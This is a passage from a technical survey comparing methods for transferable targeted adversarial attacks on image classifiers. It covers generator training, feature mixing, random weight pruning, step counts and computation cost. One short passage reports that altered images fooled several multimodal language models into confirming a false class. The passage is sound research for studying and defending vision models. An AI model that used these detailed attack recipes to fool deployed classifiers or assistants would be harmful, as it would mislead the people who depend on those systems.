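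### Training a generator for the target class

The remaining methods train a generator, a second network that alters any clean image it is given. The training loss is computed from the surrogate's response to the altered images, and the surrogate's weights stay fixed. After training, altering a new image takes one pass through the generator, but most methods require a separate generator for every target class.

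Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, call their version TTP. They trained each generator on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1,300 pictures of the target class. The main loss compares the surrogate's response to an altered image with its response to a real picture of the target. With $P'$ and $Q$ for the two responses after softmax, it is

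$$L = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P'), \qquad D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P') = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Each $D_{KL}$ term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. TTP applies the same loss to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the ordinary pictures. A further term compares neighbourhoods. It measures how similar altered images are to altered copies within a batch, does the same among real target pictures, and penalises differences between the two patterns.

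Naseer and colleagues describe this as matching distributions in feature space, without information about class boundaries. But when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" are its 1,000 class outputs. The gradient of $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$ with respect to logit $z_i$ is $p_i - q_i$, which would equal the gradient of cross-entropy if $Q$ gave the target class 100%. TTP replaces that hard label with the surrogate's outputs on real images. If the surrogate typically gives fire trucks 90% "fire truck" and 6% "tow truck" (invented figures), the generator is trained to produce roughly that mixture. The objective therefore pushes the target's probability less strongly toward 100%, where cross-entropy saturates.

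In one experiment, however, they trained generators against MoCo, a network that learns features from unlabelled pictures and has no class scores. These generators transferred better than GAP and CDA, two earlier kinds of generator trained against ordinary classifiers. A targeted attack can therefore use features from a surrogate trained without labels, although the attacker still needs pictures of the target class.

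GAP trains its generator with cross-entropy, and CDA uses a variant that compares the altered image's scores with the clean image's. TTP beat both in tests with ordinary classifiers as surrogates and ten target classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP's success rate on DenseNet-121 was 81.6%, compared with 71.7% for GAP and 73.6% for CDA. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP reached 45.8% on DenseNet-121, which is unusually high for attacks from a VGG model, while GAP and CDA each reached about 16%.

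These totals include TTP's augmented copies and neighbourhood term, but Naseer and colleagues also tested the main loss without them. In attacks from ResNet-50 on a VGG-16 trained on stylised pictures, the main loss alone had more than twice the success rate of GAP or CDA. All three methods use the same generator design, so this is reasonable evidence that the loss helps, although the loss also gives TTP access to pictures of the target class.

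Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the target-logit loss on the same ten target classes. The ensemble consisted of four ResNets.

| Budget | Surrogate | Victim | TTP | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| ε = 16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| ε = 16 | Ensemble | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| ε = 16 | Ensemble | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
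| ε = 8 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| ε = 8 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| ε = 8 | Ensemble | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| ε = 8 | Ensemble | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP performs best only with a single surrogate and the larger perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that halving the budget hurts TTP more because its generators draw recognisable patterns of the target class, which require larger perturbations. They also think TTP gains less from an ensemble because training on so many images already lets it learn good target patterns from a single surrogate.

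Both explanations are plausible, but the table compares whole attacks. TTP trains on thousands of images, while the target-logit attack uses only the image it alters, so the results can't show which loss is better. Training may also contribute to TTP's drop at ε = 8. TTP clips the generator's output to the budget during training, and a generator trained for ε = 16 could lose part of its pattern when the attacker clips its output to ε = 8.

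*Two Heads Are Better Than One* found a similar reversal using the released TTP generators. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the target-logit loss with averaged fine-tuning scored 78.8% at ε = 16 and 44.8% at ε = 8, against 79.5% and 38.6% for TTP. On Inception-v3, however, TTP led at both budgets. It reached 39.8% at ε = 16, where no refined iterative attack exceeded 24.4%, and kept a small lead at ε = 8. C-GSP, a single generator trained to cover all ten targets, averaged 51.5% over the three victims at ε = 16 but only 6.3% at ε = 8.

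The most direct comparison for TTP's objective is with another trained generator, which Weng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy at T = 5. It averaged 92.0%, compared with 83.1% for TTP. Cross-entropy needs only the target's label, so access to pictures of the target class can't explain the higher score, although other differences in training might. TTP may therefore have outperformed earlier generators more because it avoids the saturation of ordinary cross-entropy than because it matches the target's distribution.

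## Disturbing the surrogate while the attack runs

Another group of attacks keeps the target-logit loss but interferes with the surrogate at every step, by mixing other images' activations into its layers, deleting some of its weights, or transforming the image before it enters the surrogate. Several of these attacks act on features, so they are easy to confuse with feature-based attacks. Their large gains come from the interference and are not evidence that a loss computed on features beats one computed on class scores.

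### Objective and disturbance

Every attack has an objective and a network through which it computes the objective's gradient. A disturbance changes the network and leaves the objective alone. If $\omega$ stands for everything drawn at random in one step, the attack tries to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[J\big(F_\omega(x'), y_t\big)\big]$$

where $F_\omega$ is the surrogate with that step's disturbance and $J$ is still an output loss. Basic input diversity is the simplest case, with the resizing and padding counted as part of $F_\omega$. A feature-based objective would replace $J$ itself, for example with the distance between two sets of activations.

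Papers don't always distinguish disturbing the surrogate from using a feature-based loss. Weng and colleagues, in the paper that introduced normalised logit calibration, list Clean Feature Mixup, which disturbs the surrogate, alongside the Feature Distribution Attack, as if both were feature-based in the same sense. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead call Clean Feature Mixup a form of augmentation and contrast it with attacks whose loss comes from an intermediate layer.

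The idea behind all these disturbances is that a perturbation which still works under random interference can't depend on a few quirks of the surrogate. Suppose one perturbation raises the target's logit by 9 through a single channel, another raises it by 9 through nine channels that add 1 each, and interference silences each channel independently on 10% of steps. The first perturbation then achieves nothing on 10% of steps, while the second still raises the logit by at least 6 on more than 99% of them. The first would also fail completely against a victim that has no equivalent of its single channel.

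Both perturbations still raise the logit by 8.1 on average, so in this simple case the average target-logit loss does not favour the second. The gradient can favour it, because when interference turns off the single channel, no gradient flows through that channel and the attack uses other channels for that step.

### Clean Feature Mixup

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) describes the interference as competition. While the attack pushes an image toward its target class, some competing perturbations push it toward other classes and others push it back toward the true class. Optimising these perturbations would take extra backward passes, so Clean Feature Mixup imitates them with the features of unaltered images.

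The attack works on a batch of 20 images. Before the first step, it runs the clean images through the surrogate once and stores the outputs of all the fully connected layers and the deeper convolutional layers. It takes these outputs before the activation function, which can discard information. The deeper convolutional layers are those whose output has a spatial size at most a sixteenth of the input's, usually the layers after two rounds of pooling. It skips earlier layers because their features vary a lot when input diversity resizes the image, and mixing them could disturb the attack too much.

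At each step, every selected layer has a 10% chance of mixing. If it mixes, it shuffles the stored features among the 20 images and computes

$$f' = (1 - \alpha) \odot f + \alpha \odot f^{c}$$

Here $f$ denotes the altered image's features and $f^c$ denotes the stored features that the shuffle assigned to it. The vector $\alpha$ holds one random weight per channel, between 0 and 0.75, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its weight.

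Suppose one activation is 2 for the clean image and 10 for the altered image, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for that channel. Mixing in the image's own clean features gives 6, which removes half of the rise the perturbation caused. If the stored value comes from a different picture and is −4, the result is 3. Features from a different picture also push the output toward that picture's class, somewhat as an attack targeting that class would.

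Mixing also changes the gradient. Because the stored features are constants, the gradient passed back through the layer is $(1 - \alpha) \odot \partial J / \partial f'$, so the channels contribute to the pixel gradient in different proportions each time features are mixed.

Byun and colleagues used the target-logit loss and ε = 16 for every attack they compared. Each attack ran for 300 steps except Clean Feature Mixup, which ran for 299 to make up for the pass that stores the features. The table shows average success rates on nine convolutional networks, excluding the surrogate.

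| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Resized diverse input | 44.0% | 4.9% |
| Object-based diverse input | 66.0% | 21.7% |
| Clean Feature Mixup with resized diverse input | 72.0% | 32.9% |

The Inception-v3 column is the most surprising, because changing the loss had barely improved transfer from that surrogate. With the loss held fixed, feature mixing raised the success rate from 4.0% to 26.2% on ResNet-50 and from 7.0% to 39.1% on DenseNet-121. Much of the poor transfer from Inception-v3 therefore seems to come from overfitting to the surrogate, which a better loss doesn't fix.

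Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, are harder to attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, feature mixing raised the average success rate across five of them from 5.7% to 21.8%, but the rate on ViT, the original design, was only 4.3%.

In an ablation with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ten difficult victims, resized diverse input alone averaged 41.0%. Mixing in only the image's own clean features gave 55.7%, and shuffling the clean features across the batch gave 61.9%. Mixing in the current features of the other images under attack, instead of their clean ones, gave 59.2%, and using one random weight for all channels gave 61.0%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the interference itself, and the clean features and per-channel weights add only a few points.

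The pull back toward the true class also seems unnecessary when other images supply interference. In a batch of 20, the shuffle gives an image its own features one time in 20 on average. Byun and colleagues tried batches of 5, 10, 20 and 30, which lowered that share from a fifth to a thirtieth, and the success rate stayed between 61.0% and 61.9%.

### Removing the largest component

Truncated feature mixing changes what the attack mixes in. Weng and colleagues arrange a clean feature map as a matrix $X$ with one row per channel and one column per position. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each of which is a fixed combination of channels whose strength varies across the picture. They remove the largest component and mix in the rest:

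$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^T$$

Here $s_1$ is the component's size, $u_1$ gives its channel weights and $v_1$ gives its strength at each position. Earlier research had found that this component contributes most to a network's prediction, so Weng and colleagues expected the remainder to be less specific to the surrogate. They also limited the mixing to convolutional layers.

The improvement over Clean Feature Mixup is small. With the target-logit loss and 300 steps, the average over ten convolutional networks (including the surrogate when it is one of them) rose from 74.6% to 75.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, from 66.3% to 67.3% with DenseNet-121, from 78.4% to 80.4% with the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and from 39.2% to 40.9% with Inception-v3. The clearest gain was with Inception-v3 as the surrogate against six harder victims (five transformers and the adversarially trained ResNet-50),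 where the average rose from 8.9% to 12.4%.

A further test gives mixed support for removing the largest component. Using normalised calibration with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, removing the component gave 80.6% and adding a second copy of it gave 77.7%, as the theory predicts. With DenseNet-121, adding a second copy gave 73.8%, worse than removing all of the component (74.8%) but better than removing half of it (72.2%). On the six harder victims, adding a second copy gave the best result, 25.7% compared with 24.8% for removal.

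Weng and colleagues print the mixing formula with $\alpha$ multiplying the altered image's features, whereas in Clean Feature Mixup it multiplies the clean features. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.75, implementing the formula as printed would raise the clean features' average weight from 37.5% to 62.5%, a much stronger disturbance. The reversal is probably a notation error, since they report following Clean Feature Mixup's settings.

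### Learning the disturbance

Random clean features aren't chosen to counter the particular perturbation under construction. In Feature Tuning Mixup, Liang and colleagues add a disturbance $\Delta$ that the attack learns as it runs:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\Delta} J\big(F_\Delta(x'), y_t\big)$$

The attack changes the image to lower the loss and the disturbance $\Delta$ to raise it. Finding the worst $\Delta$ at every step would take many extra passes, so the method updates $\Delta$ only once per step and carries the result over to the next. A single backward pass provides the gradients for both the image and $\Delta$.

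Each selected layer has its own disturbance $\Delta_k$ and a 10% chance of being active at a given step. An active layer mixes in clean features and adds the new gradient to $\Delta_k$. The other layers keep applying the disturbance they already have. In every case, the method rescales the disturbance to about 1% of the features' length:

$$\bar f_k = f_k + 0.01\,\lVert f_k\rVert\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}$$

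If the features have a length of 200, the learned disturbance has a length of about 2, no matter how much gradient has accumulated. A variant attacks two copies of the surrogate with independent disturbances, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

These are average success rates after 300 steps with the target-logit loss. The averages over ten convolutional networks include the surrogate.

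| Attack | ResNet-50 to ten convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception-v3 to ten convolutional networks | Inception-v3 to five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Feature Mixup | 74.6% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 8.9% |
| Feature Tuning Mixup | 77.4% | 26.7% | 42.4% | 11.5% |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies | 79.5% | 29.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% |

The extra copy alone doesn't explain the last row's advantage over Clean Feature Mixup, since Liang and colleagues found that two copies with learned disturbances beat five copies with ordinary feature mixing. But the benefit of learning the disturbance varies a lot between surrogates. With LeViT, a transformer that also uses convolutions, it raised the average over seven convolutional victims from 31.0% to 46.1%. With ViT, the average over ten convolutional victims rose only from 17.4% to 18.5%.

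Liang and colleagues also showed 100 altered images, made with the two-copy variant on ViT, to four multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2, Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o. When asked whether the picture was a photo of the target class, the models answered yes for 27 to 47 of the images. This is an easier test than getting a model to name the target unprompted. It's also hard to know how much the attack contributed without the rate of yes answers for the clean photographs.

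### Deleting weights at random

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, looked for overfitting in the surrogate's weights. For each altered image, they estimated how much each weight in ResNet-50 contributed to the loss, then removed the most important 0.5%. Before the removal, every attack they tested made ResNet-50 predict the target class for about 98% of images. The table shows each attack's success rate after the removal, next to its average transfer rate to five transformers and CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs.

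| Attack | Success on the surrogate after removal | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic input diversity | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Object-based diverse input | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Resized diverse input | 28.6% | 9.2% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| Random parameter pruning | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Removing the least important 0.5% of weights changed almost nothing. Attacks that depend less on a few weights generally transfer better, but object-based diverse input is a clear exception: it transfers much better than resized diverse input, although its success on the surrogate falls further when the important weights are removed. Dependence on a few weights therefore explains at most part of why attacks fail to transfer.

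Random parameter pruning (RaPA) is designed to reduce this dependence. Before each gradient computation, it sets a small random share of the weights to zero in the linear layers and in the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each channel. The share is 5% for ResNet-50 and differs between surrogates. At each step, RaPA averages five gradients, each computed with a new random selection of zeroed weights. The loss is again the target's logit.

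Su and colleagues argue that the random deletion amounts to adding a penalty on important weights. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each weight $\theta_i$, their approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[J] \approx J + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

The average change to each weight is $-p\theta_i$, which adds a term $-p\sum_i \theta_i\,\partial J/\partial\theta_i$. The derivation assumes this average is about zero because $p$ is small. But the added term shrinks in proportion to $p$, just as the penalty does, so a small $p$ doesn't justify dropping the term while keeping the penalty.

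The target's logit is a linear function of the weights in ResNet-50's last layer, so its second derivatives with respect to those weights are zero and the supposed penalty disappears. Randomly deleting those weights only multiplies the average loss by $1 - p$. Consistent with this, pruning only the last layer gave an average success rate of 41.1% over sixteen victims, about the same as resized diverse input without pruning (42.0%), while pruning only the normalisation layers gave 72.1%. Su and colleagues attribute the last layer's low success rate to ResNet-50 having just one linear layer, which may also contribute.

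Nearly all of RaPA's benefit on ResNet-50 thus comes from pruning parameters in the normalisation layers. Setting a channel's scale to zero in such a layer replaces the whole channel with a constant, so on this surrogate RaPA is close to disabling random channels. This makes it more like feature mixing than the word "pruning" suggests.

The main results use 1,000 steps and five gradients per step for every attack.

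| Surrogate | Victims | Clean Feature Mixup | Feature Tuning Mixup | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Five transformers and CLIP | 32.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Five transformers and CLIP | 22.3% | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Ten convolutional networks, including the surrogate | 54.9% | not reported | 68.0% |
| ViT | Ten convolutional networks | 40.1% | not reported | 51.2% |

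RaPA's lead is large in all four rows, and repeated runs varied by at most two percentage points on any victim. The lead was much smaller when the attack used five surrogates together, with 63.3% for RaPA and 60.7% for Clean Feature Mixup. This would make sense if random deletion partly substitutes for having several different surrogates.

Learning the disturbance makes little difference with this larger budget. On the same five transformers, attacked from ResNet-50, Feature Tuning Mixup led Clean Feature Mixup by 4.9 points in Liang and colleagues' 300-step comparison, but by only 1.1 points here. Averaging five random mixes at each step may already provide most of the benefit of learning the disturbance. However, Liang and colleagues' test with several copies suggests otherwise, so the longer run may also help explain the smaller lead.

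### Disturbing the input, and disturbing too much

Object-based diverse input renders the picture on 3D objects before passing it to the network, and doesn't modify any layer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 20.4% on the five transformers, close to the 21.8% of Clean Feature Mixup. An attack evidently doesn't need to modify features directly to get most of this benefit.

Combining two strong disturbances can lower the success rate. Liang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 together and averaged the success rates over twelve networks, including both surrogates. Object-based diverse input reached 57.4% and Clean Feature Mixup 65.2%, but the two together reached only 52.2%. Even on Inception-v3, one of the surrogates, success fell from 97.0% with Clean Feature Mixup alone to 81.3% with both. Combining Clean Feature Mixup with a milder disturbance, copies of the image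 with reduced pixel values, raised the average to 71.5%.

The surrogate must still recognise images while disturbed. When Feature Tuning Mixup mixed clean features into every selected layer at every step, instead of a tenth of them, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero.

### Changing the loss under a fixed disturbance

The main comparisons by Byun, Liang, Su and their respective colleagues all use the target-logit loss, so they can't show whether a different objective would help once the surrogate is disturbed. By contrast, Weng and colleagues ran resized diverse input and Clean Feature Mixup with both the target-logit loss and normalised calibration. The rates are averages over sixteen networks, including the surrogate.

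| Surrogate | Resized diverse input, target logit | Resized diverse input, normalised | Clean Feature Mixup, target logit | Clean Feature Mixup, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 58.2% | 62.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 59.6% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.3% | 49.2% | 53.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.4% | 27.8% | 27.9% |

With the target-logit loss, adding feature mixing gains 15 to 25 percentage points. Changing the loss gains at most about four points, with or without feature mixing. Neither improvement makes the other redundant. With DenseNet-121, the better loss adds 4.3 points with feature mixing and 1.1 points without it. With Inception-v3, the choice between these losses makes little difference, with or without feature mixing.

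Both losses avoid the main weakness of ordinary cross-entropy, so the table understates how much a poor objective can hurt an attack. Running ordinary cross-entropy with Clean Feature Mixup would show how much of that harm remains when the attack disturbs the surrogate.

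## Why targeted attacks need hundreds of steps, and what they cost

The attacks in the previous section ran for 300 to 1,000 steps, while a standard untargeted attack runs for ten. A targeted attack usually fools its surrogate within the first few steps, and the later steps mostly raise the success rate on the victim. The gain from these later steps depends on the loss, and there is almost none without a random transformation of the image.

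### Success after 20, 100 and 300 steps

A targeted attack can converge on the surrogate, and so appear finished, long before it converges on the victim. Weng and colleagues found that with cross-entropy on ResNet-50, the target's lead over other classes soon levels off. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) likewise report that the surrogate's confidence in the target soon approaches 100% if the attack doesn't transform the image.

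The attack has barely started to work on the victim model. Zhao and colleagues measured targeted success rates at three points in each attack, and all the attacks used momentum, smoothing and input diversity.

| Surrogate and victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Poincaré-plus-triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
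| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Poincaré-plus-triplet | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Target logit | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Poincaré-plus-triplet | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
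| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Target logit | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |

After 20 steps with ResNet-50 as the source model, the three losses are within three percentage points of each other. After 300, the target-logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points. Most of its advantage on this pair therefore appears after step 20, and a 20-step experiment would have missed it.

The returns diminish quickly, though. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the target-logit loss gains 34 points between steps 20 and 100, but only nine over the next 200. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports 70.0% for this loss after 200 steps. Its 200-step rate for cross-entropy, 44.9%, is slightly above Zhao and colleagues' 300-step rate, so cross-entropy has probably stopped improving by step 200.

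Extra steps don't always help. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy's success rate stays below 1% at every point and changes by only a few images out of 1,000. The target-logit loss improves with more steps on the same surrogate, so the surrogate alone can't explain why cross-entropy makes no progress. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, the success rate of Poincaré-plus-triplet falls from 8.3% at 100 steps to 7.7% at 300.

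### How a short run reverses a ranking

Stopping early can also favour the wrong loss. Zhao and colleagues tested the three losses on an easy ensemble task with six networks, three from the Inception family and three ResNets. They held out one network at a time as the victim and attacked the others together, so the surrogates always included networks from the victim's family. The table shows averages over the six victims.

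| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Target logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

Poincaré-plus-triplet beats cross-entropy on all six victims at 20 steps but loses to it on all six at 100. Li, Deng and colleagues, who introduced Poincaré-plus-triplet, tested it with 20 steps on ensembles, the setting where it looks best. Their result may be correct for 20 steps, but they presented it as evidence of better transfer when it shows that the loss converges sooner.

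Zhao and colleagues argue that comparing attacks before they converge is misleading, and that limiting a realistic attacker to fewer than several thousand steps makes little sense. This is persuasive for security testing, which measures how much damage an attacker could do. A ranking at 20 steps would still be relevant if the attacker had time for only 20 steps.

This test is a poor way to compare losses, even with a longer run. By 100 steps, the target-logit loss and cross-entropy are only 0.4 points apart, because nearly every attack succeeds when the victim model resembles the surrogates.

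### The later steps don't make the perturbation larger

The distance a targeted attack has to cover does not seem to explain why it needs more steps. With a step size of 2 and a budget of 16, a colour value can reach its limit in eight steps. Over 300 steps, it could cross the whole permitted range, from −16 to +16, more than 18 times. If distance were the obstacle, larger steps should shorten the attack considerably, but Zhao and colleagues found that they improved success only slightly.

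Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran attacks from ResNet-50 for 900 steps and measured the size of the perturbations. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, their figures correspond to a root mean square change per colour value of about 15.2 for an attack without input transformations and about 15.5 for their strongest attack, both close to the maximum of 16. The average success rate over 14 victim models was 0.8% for the attack without transformations and 83.0% for the strongest attack.

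The two attacks made changes of almost the same size, so they must differ in the pattern of those changes, mainly in which values they raised and which they lowered. After the first few steps, a targeted attack mostly revises which values to raise and which to lower.

### Does the margin need time to grow?

If Weng and colleagues are right about margin saturation, the attack needs many steps because it has to keep widening the target class's lead until the image also crosses the victim model's decision boundary. Their plots fit this explanation, since the lead on ResNet-50 kept growing when the logits were divided by 5 or 20, as it did with the target-logit loss.

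However, a loss that avoids saturation isn't enough. The attack that reached only 0.8% used one of Weng and colleagues' remedies, dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, and ran for three times the usual number of steps. Adding basic input diversity raised its success rate to 22.4%. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, an earlier paper from the same group (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared several losses over 300 steps and found notable gains only when the attack also transformed the image.

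Cross-entropy does not always stall early. In the easy ensemble test, it gained 36 points between steps 20 and 100, compared with 12.5 points when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The loss may take longer to minimize on several surrogates than on one, which would keep its gradient useful for longer. The margin explanation therefore helps predict which losses can benefit from extra steps, but it does not explain why those steps improve transfer.

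### Does the attack need many random samples?

Input diversity may also explain why targeted attacks need so many steps. Zhao and colleagues found that, unlike momentum or smoothing, it produces substantial targeted transfer on its own. The transformation changes at every step, so each gradient reflects only one of the many transformations the perturbation has to work under.

A simple calculation shows how this could require hundreds of steps. Suppose that raising one colour value helps on average, and that the push from a single transformation has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Momentum without decay adds up the pushes. If they are independent, their sum has the right sign about 62% of the time after 10 steps, 84% after 100, 96% after 300 and 99.9% after 900. These numbers are invented, and real gradients change as the image changes, but the measurements follow the same kind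 of curve, with large early gains and smaller later ones.

If this explanation is right, averaging the gradient over several transformed copies at each step should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with ten copies per step, keeping ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figures are averages over seven convolutional networks and seven transformers. Block shuffle and rotation, in the table, cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. H-Aug applies random combinations of transformations chosen to shift the network's attention.

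| Transformation | Convolutional networks, one copy | Convolutional networks, ten copies | Transformers, one copy | Transformers, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Object-based diverse input | 73.7% | 87.0% | 42.5% | 63.6% |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 77.2% | 82.6% | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| H-Aug | 81.9% | 90.4% | 55.7% | 73.3% |
| S4ST | 92.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

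Without a transformation, all ten copies are identical, so averaging them changes nothing. With random transformations, averaging helps in every case, often by a lot. Evidently, one copy per step still gave the attack too few samples, even after 900 steps.

Attacks that use stronger transformations also seem to need more steps. Peng and colleagues found that these attacks gained considerably from running beyond 300 steps. When Liu and colleagues transformed blocks of the image separately, success peaked at six blocks. They attribute the decline with more blocks to attacks that no longer converged within 900 steps.

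Still, sampling can't fully explain why targeted attacks need so many steps. The attack apparently also needs to change the image and compute the next gradient from the changed version. If steps only collected random samples, 30 steps with ten copies each would work as well as 300 steps with one copy, but Peng and colleagues report better results from one copy per step than from several copies with fewer steps. Untargeted attacks can also use the same random transformations, yet they level off after about ten steps.

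### Does the attack need to build a pattern that other networks recognise?

Targeted attacks may need more steps than untargeted ones because a targeted perturbation has to create a pattern that other networks also classify as, say, a church, while an untargeted one only has to disrupt the evidence for the true class.

The finished images fit this description both in Zhao and colleagues' test, where the perturbation was unlimited, and in Liu and colleagues' examples, which kept to the usual perturbation budget. In the latter, part of a bird's crest came to resemble church windows, and the background behind a flock of geese took on the texture of a conch shell.

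Zhao and colleagues' unlimited attacks succeeded more often than attacks on photographs between the same two networks, which also suggests that the original photograph makes the task harder. But the two tests used different target classes, and only the attacks on photographs used momentum, so the photograph and the budget may explain only part of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues used the target-logit loss on ResNet-50 to make a single perturbation for each target class, independent of the image. These perturbations worked on fewer than a quarter of photographs, even on ResNet-50 itself. Attacks computed for each photograph nearly always fool their surrogate, so much of the optimization must go into adapting the perturbation to the photograph. The single perturbations worked far better on VGG-16, yet VGG-16 is one of the worst surrogates for transfer. A pattern that strongly raises the target's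 score on one network may therefore have little effect on others.

Liu and colleagues measured this disagreement more generally. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the 100 others with the most similar features, then checked how much two networks' lists overlapped. On clean images, the lists from ResNet-50 and the victim networks overlapped by 42% on average. After an attack without transformations, the overlap fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from random lists. Effective transformations prevented much of this decline.

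Liu and colleagues infer that transformations help by keeping the networks' features aligned, but their measure of alignment partly reflects whether the attack succeeded. If an attack fools only the surrogate, the surrogate groups the images by target class while the victims still group them by original content. The measured overlap would therefore fall whatever caused the attack to fail on the victims.

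These experiments suggest a plausible reason why targeted attacks need more steps than untargeted ones, but they don't show that a target-like pattern takes hundreds of steps to form, because none of them measured how quickly it forms. The sampling explanation has better direct evidence, since the ten-copy experiment changed only the number of samples per step. The two explanations are compatible, because a pattern that many networks recognise probably also survives many random transformations.

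### Counting gradient computations

The number of steps is only one part of an attack's cost. Each step may compute a gradient for several surrogates and for several transformed copies of the image:

$$\text{gradient computations} = \text{steps} \times \text{surrogates} \times \text{copies per step}$$

A 10-step untargeted attack on one network needs 10 gradient computations per image, while a 300-step targeted attack on four networks needs 1,200, or 120 times as many. The table applies the formula to these and other attacks.

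| Attack | Steps | Surrogates | Copies per step | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard untargeted | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Standard targeted | 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Targeted, four surrogates | 300 | 4 | 1 | 1,200 |
| S4ST | 900 | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| S4ST, four surrogates | 900 | 4 | 1 | 3,600 |
| Random parameter pruning | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| S4ST, ten copies | 900 | 1 | 10 | 9,000 |

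Adding different surrogates can be a better use of computation than adding copies. S4ST with four surrogates averaged 98.6% on the convolutional networks and 92.5% on the transformers. With ten copies on ResNet-50 alone, it reached 95.8% and 83.7%, even though it computed 2.5 times as many gradients. However, the attacker needs four suitable networks, and gradients from deeper networks take longer to compute.

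Attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which gives every untargeted attack ten steps, ordinary momentum averaged 38.3% and an enhanced version averaged 54.7%, but the enhanced version used more computation because it computes several gradients per step. The same problem can arise when comparing targeted attacks by step count.

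### Measured running times

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues ran a 300-step attack in batches of 20 images on an NVIDIA Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card. It took about three seconds per image, or 10 milliseconds per step. If each gradient took the same time, the same attack on four surrogates would take about 12 seconds per image, more than twice the five seconds the NIPS contest allowed.

Newer cards are much faster. On an RTX 4090, Liu and colleagues ran 900 steps with ResNet-50 as the source model in 1.24 seconds per image without transformations, or about 1.4 milliseconds per step. Part of the difference is due to image size, because images in the older test had about 1.8 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image.

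In *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues used one RTX 3090 to compare several attacks, averaging over 2,000 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their method, ITDS, combines two modifications, competing gradients and spatial distance stretching. The structure-invariant attack applies a different transformation to each block of the image.

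| Attack | Time per image | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 0.39 s | 2.8 GB |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 0.42 s | 3.2 GB |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 4.5 s | 18.8 GB |
| ITDS | 5.7 s | 2.9 GB |
| Structure-invariant attack | 7.2 s | 19.0 GB |

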